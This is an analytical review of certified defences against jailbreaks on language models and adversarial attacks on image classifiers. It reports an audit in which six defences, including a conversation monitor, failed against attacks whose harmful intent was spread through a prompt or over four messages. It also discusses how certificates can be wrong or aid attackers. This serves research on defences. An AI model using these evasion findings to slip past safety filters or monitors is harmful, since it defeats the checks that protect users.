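Erase-and-Check has the clearest proof of the six. It deletes more and more tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker adds a suffix no longer than the maximum deletion, one of these versions is the bare harmful request, so the filter catches such attacks at least as often as it catches bare requests, whatever the suffix contains. Unlike SmoothLLM's certificate, this one doesn't require the suffix to be fragile, but it applies only to attacks that consist of a harmful request followed by a suffix.

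Without any defence, the 100 jailbreaks succeeded 13.33% of the time on average across the six models. The table shows the results with each defence.

| Defence | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters disables the attack | Attacks succeeded 15.17% of the time |
| Erase-and-Check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes a harmful request | 13.16%, whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt |
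| Semantic smoothing | Rewording the prompt breaks the attack | 16.00% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Masking words and having the model fill them in removes the attack | 10.66% |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are statistically unusual text | 11.53%; the perplexity score flagged none of 3,000 records |
| Conversation monitor | Signs of harm build up from message to message | Missed 87.9% of 2,526 successful attacks |

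Pratap and colleagues conclude that all six assumptions failed. For SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, they attribute the failure to attacks whose harmful intent is spread through the whole prompt, so that changing or deleting part of it makes little difference. A paraphrase that keeps a prompt's meaning also keeps an attack that lies in the meaning. These failures do not contradict the proofs, because the proofs' conditions did not hold. The inventors of the perplexity filter had already said that it would miss attacks written by people.

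The models behind these averages differ widely. Four of the six refused all 100 prompts even without a defence, so almost all the information about single-message attacks comes from Phi-4, which complied with 24, and Granite 4.1, which complied with 56. With SmoothLLM, Phi-4's count rose to 38 and Granite's fell to 49. Either SmoothLLM figure shows that the k-unstable assumption fails for many of these prompts.

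The audit's further claim, that defences can make models less safe, has weaker support. Pratap and colleagues cite the rise from 24 to 38 on Phi-4, which they report as statistically significant. But it was the largest increase in 30 comparisons, and they didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Some of the other changes must come from variation between runs or errors by the judge. For example, the success rate on Gemma 4 rose from zero to 5% with the perplexity filter, which can't have caused the rise because it can only block prompts.

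The result for the monitor also needs care, because the researchers tested it with attacks spread over four messages and give no success rate for those attacks without a monitor. The published design didn't specify how to combine the evidence from successive messages, so they wrote their own rule. Their monitor gave little protection, since it raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak. It also raised an alarm in 15.1% of the others. The researchers count these as false alarms, but some may have been raised by attacks that the model resisted.

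Choosing a model that refuses the single-message attacks did not solve the problem either. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 of them, but the four-message attacks succeeded against it 75.7% of the time, even with the monitor running. The attackers in this audit knew nothing about the defences, so attackers who knew about them could presumably do at least as well. The audit can't measure what share of real attacks fall outside the certified sets, since the researchers chose the prompts, but it shows that attackers can find such attacks in public collections without any special search.

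### Certified wrong answers

Image classifiers have well-defined attack sets and sound proofs, but Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates for these models still don't amount to security. A valid certificate doesn't show that the model's answer is right or that the input is unaltered. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that it lies deep in the region the model labels "dog", the defender, who sees only the altered picture, may issue a valid certificate for "dog". Cullen and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that adversarial examples can receive certificates.

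An altered picture can get a valid certificate for the wrong label only if the model was already wrong about the original or the attack moved the picture farther than the certified radius. If the original lies within that radius, the certificate covers it too, so the model gives it the same wrong label.

A model can be wrong even without an attack. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, the model misclassified about one in five of the images that smoothing certified.

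Attacks longer than the certified radius can be hard to notice. Suppose a 224-by-224 picture is black on the left and white on the right. Shifting the boundary by one pixel changes only one column, but all 672 colour values in that column change by the full range. The Euclidean length of the change is therefore √672, or about 26, far beyond the usual certified radii. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, even ones a person would hardly notice.

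They also give a rule for converting certificates between distance measures. For an input with d values, a certified Euclidean radius of r rules out every attack that changes each value by less than r/√d. For a 224-by-224 colour image and a radius of 1, this limit is about two-thirds of one colour step.

Certificates can also help attackers, because someone who learns an image's certified radius can skip the changes within it and concentrate on larger ones. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

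Cullen and colleagues also worry more broadly that certification could become "security theater", which makes people feel safe without protecting them. A company that believes its model has guaranteed robustness may neglect other precautions. To the objection that partial protection is better than none, they reply that false confidence can divert attention from stronger measures. They argue mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data in published statistics, where critics have warned that formal guarantees can end up being used as advertising. The paper establishes that a certified answer can be wrong and that users need to know which attacks the certificate covers. Its claim that certificates could make users careless is still a prediction, and it calls for research on how people understand them.

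### Small changes as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues, writing two years before Cullen and colleagues, accept that real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. They defend certificates for small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a model that fails on invisible changes to its input can't be secure against attackers with more freedom. They add that nobody can formally define which changes preserve an input's meaning, so a proof has to use a set that can be defined.

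They also think a model that resists small changes is more likely to use features that people would accept as reasons. A classifier that recognises dogs by the tennis balls beside them may do well on ordinary photographs, but it relies on the wrong feature. They see resistance to small changes as a foundation for resisting other kinds of change too.

The minimum-requirement argument is sound where outsiders supply digital files and can alter every value. It is weaker where they can't, because a camera-based system might fail the test in a way no attacker could exploit. The argument is also only that resistance to small changes is necessary for security, not that it is sufficient. Cullen and colleagues dispute the claim that a certificate is sufficient, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

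Mangal and colleagues' other main argument is that proofs end the cycle of attack and repair. This is correct within the certified set, and it is a real advance over defences without proofs. But attackers can move outside the set, and those who succeeded against the audited language models did so without knowing the set existed.

Defenders can enforce some limits on attackers. An application can write its own template and prevent users from changing it, as Cheng and colleagues assume. But it can't enforce a limit on how many tokens an attacker changes or how far he moves an image, because it never sees the original. The size of the attack set there is a prediction about attackers, which no proof about the model can confirm.

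A certificate can still be useful while the system is running. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that certify each input as it arrives and decline to answer when they can't. Cullen and colleagues, despite their doubts, say that the absence of a certificate is the one reliable signal that current methods give a user. Both positions support sending uncertified inputs to a person or a slower check. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, this would have meant setting aside about 30% of the images at a radius of 0.14, even though none of the images had been attacked.
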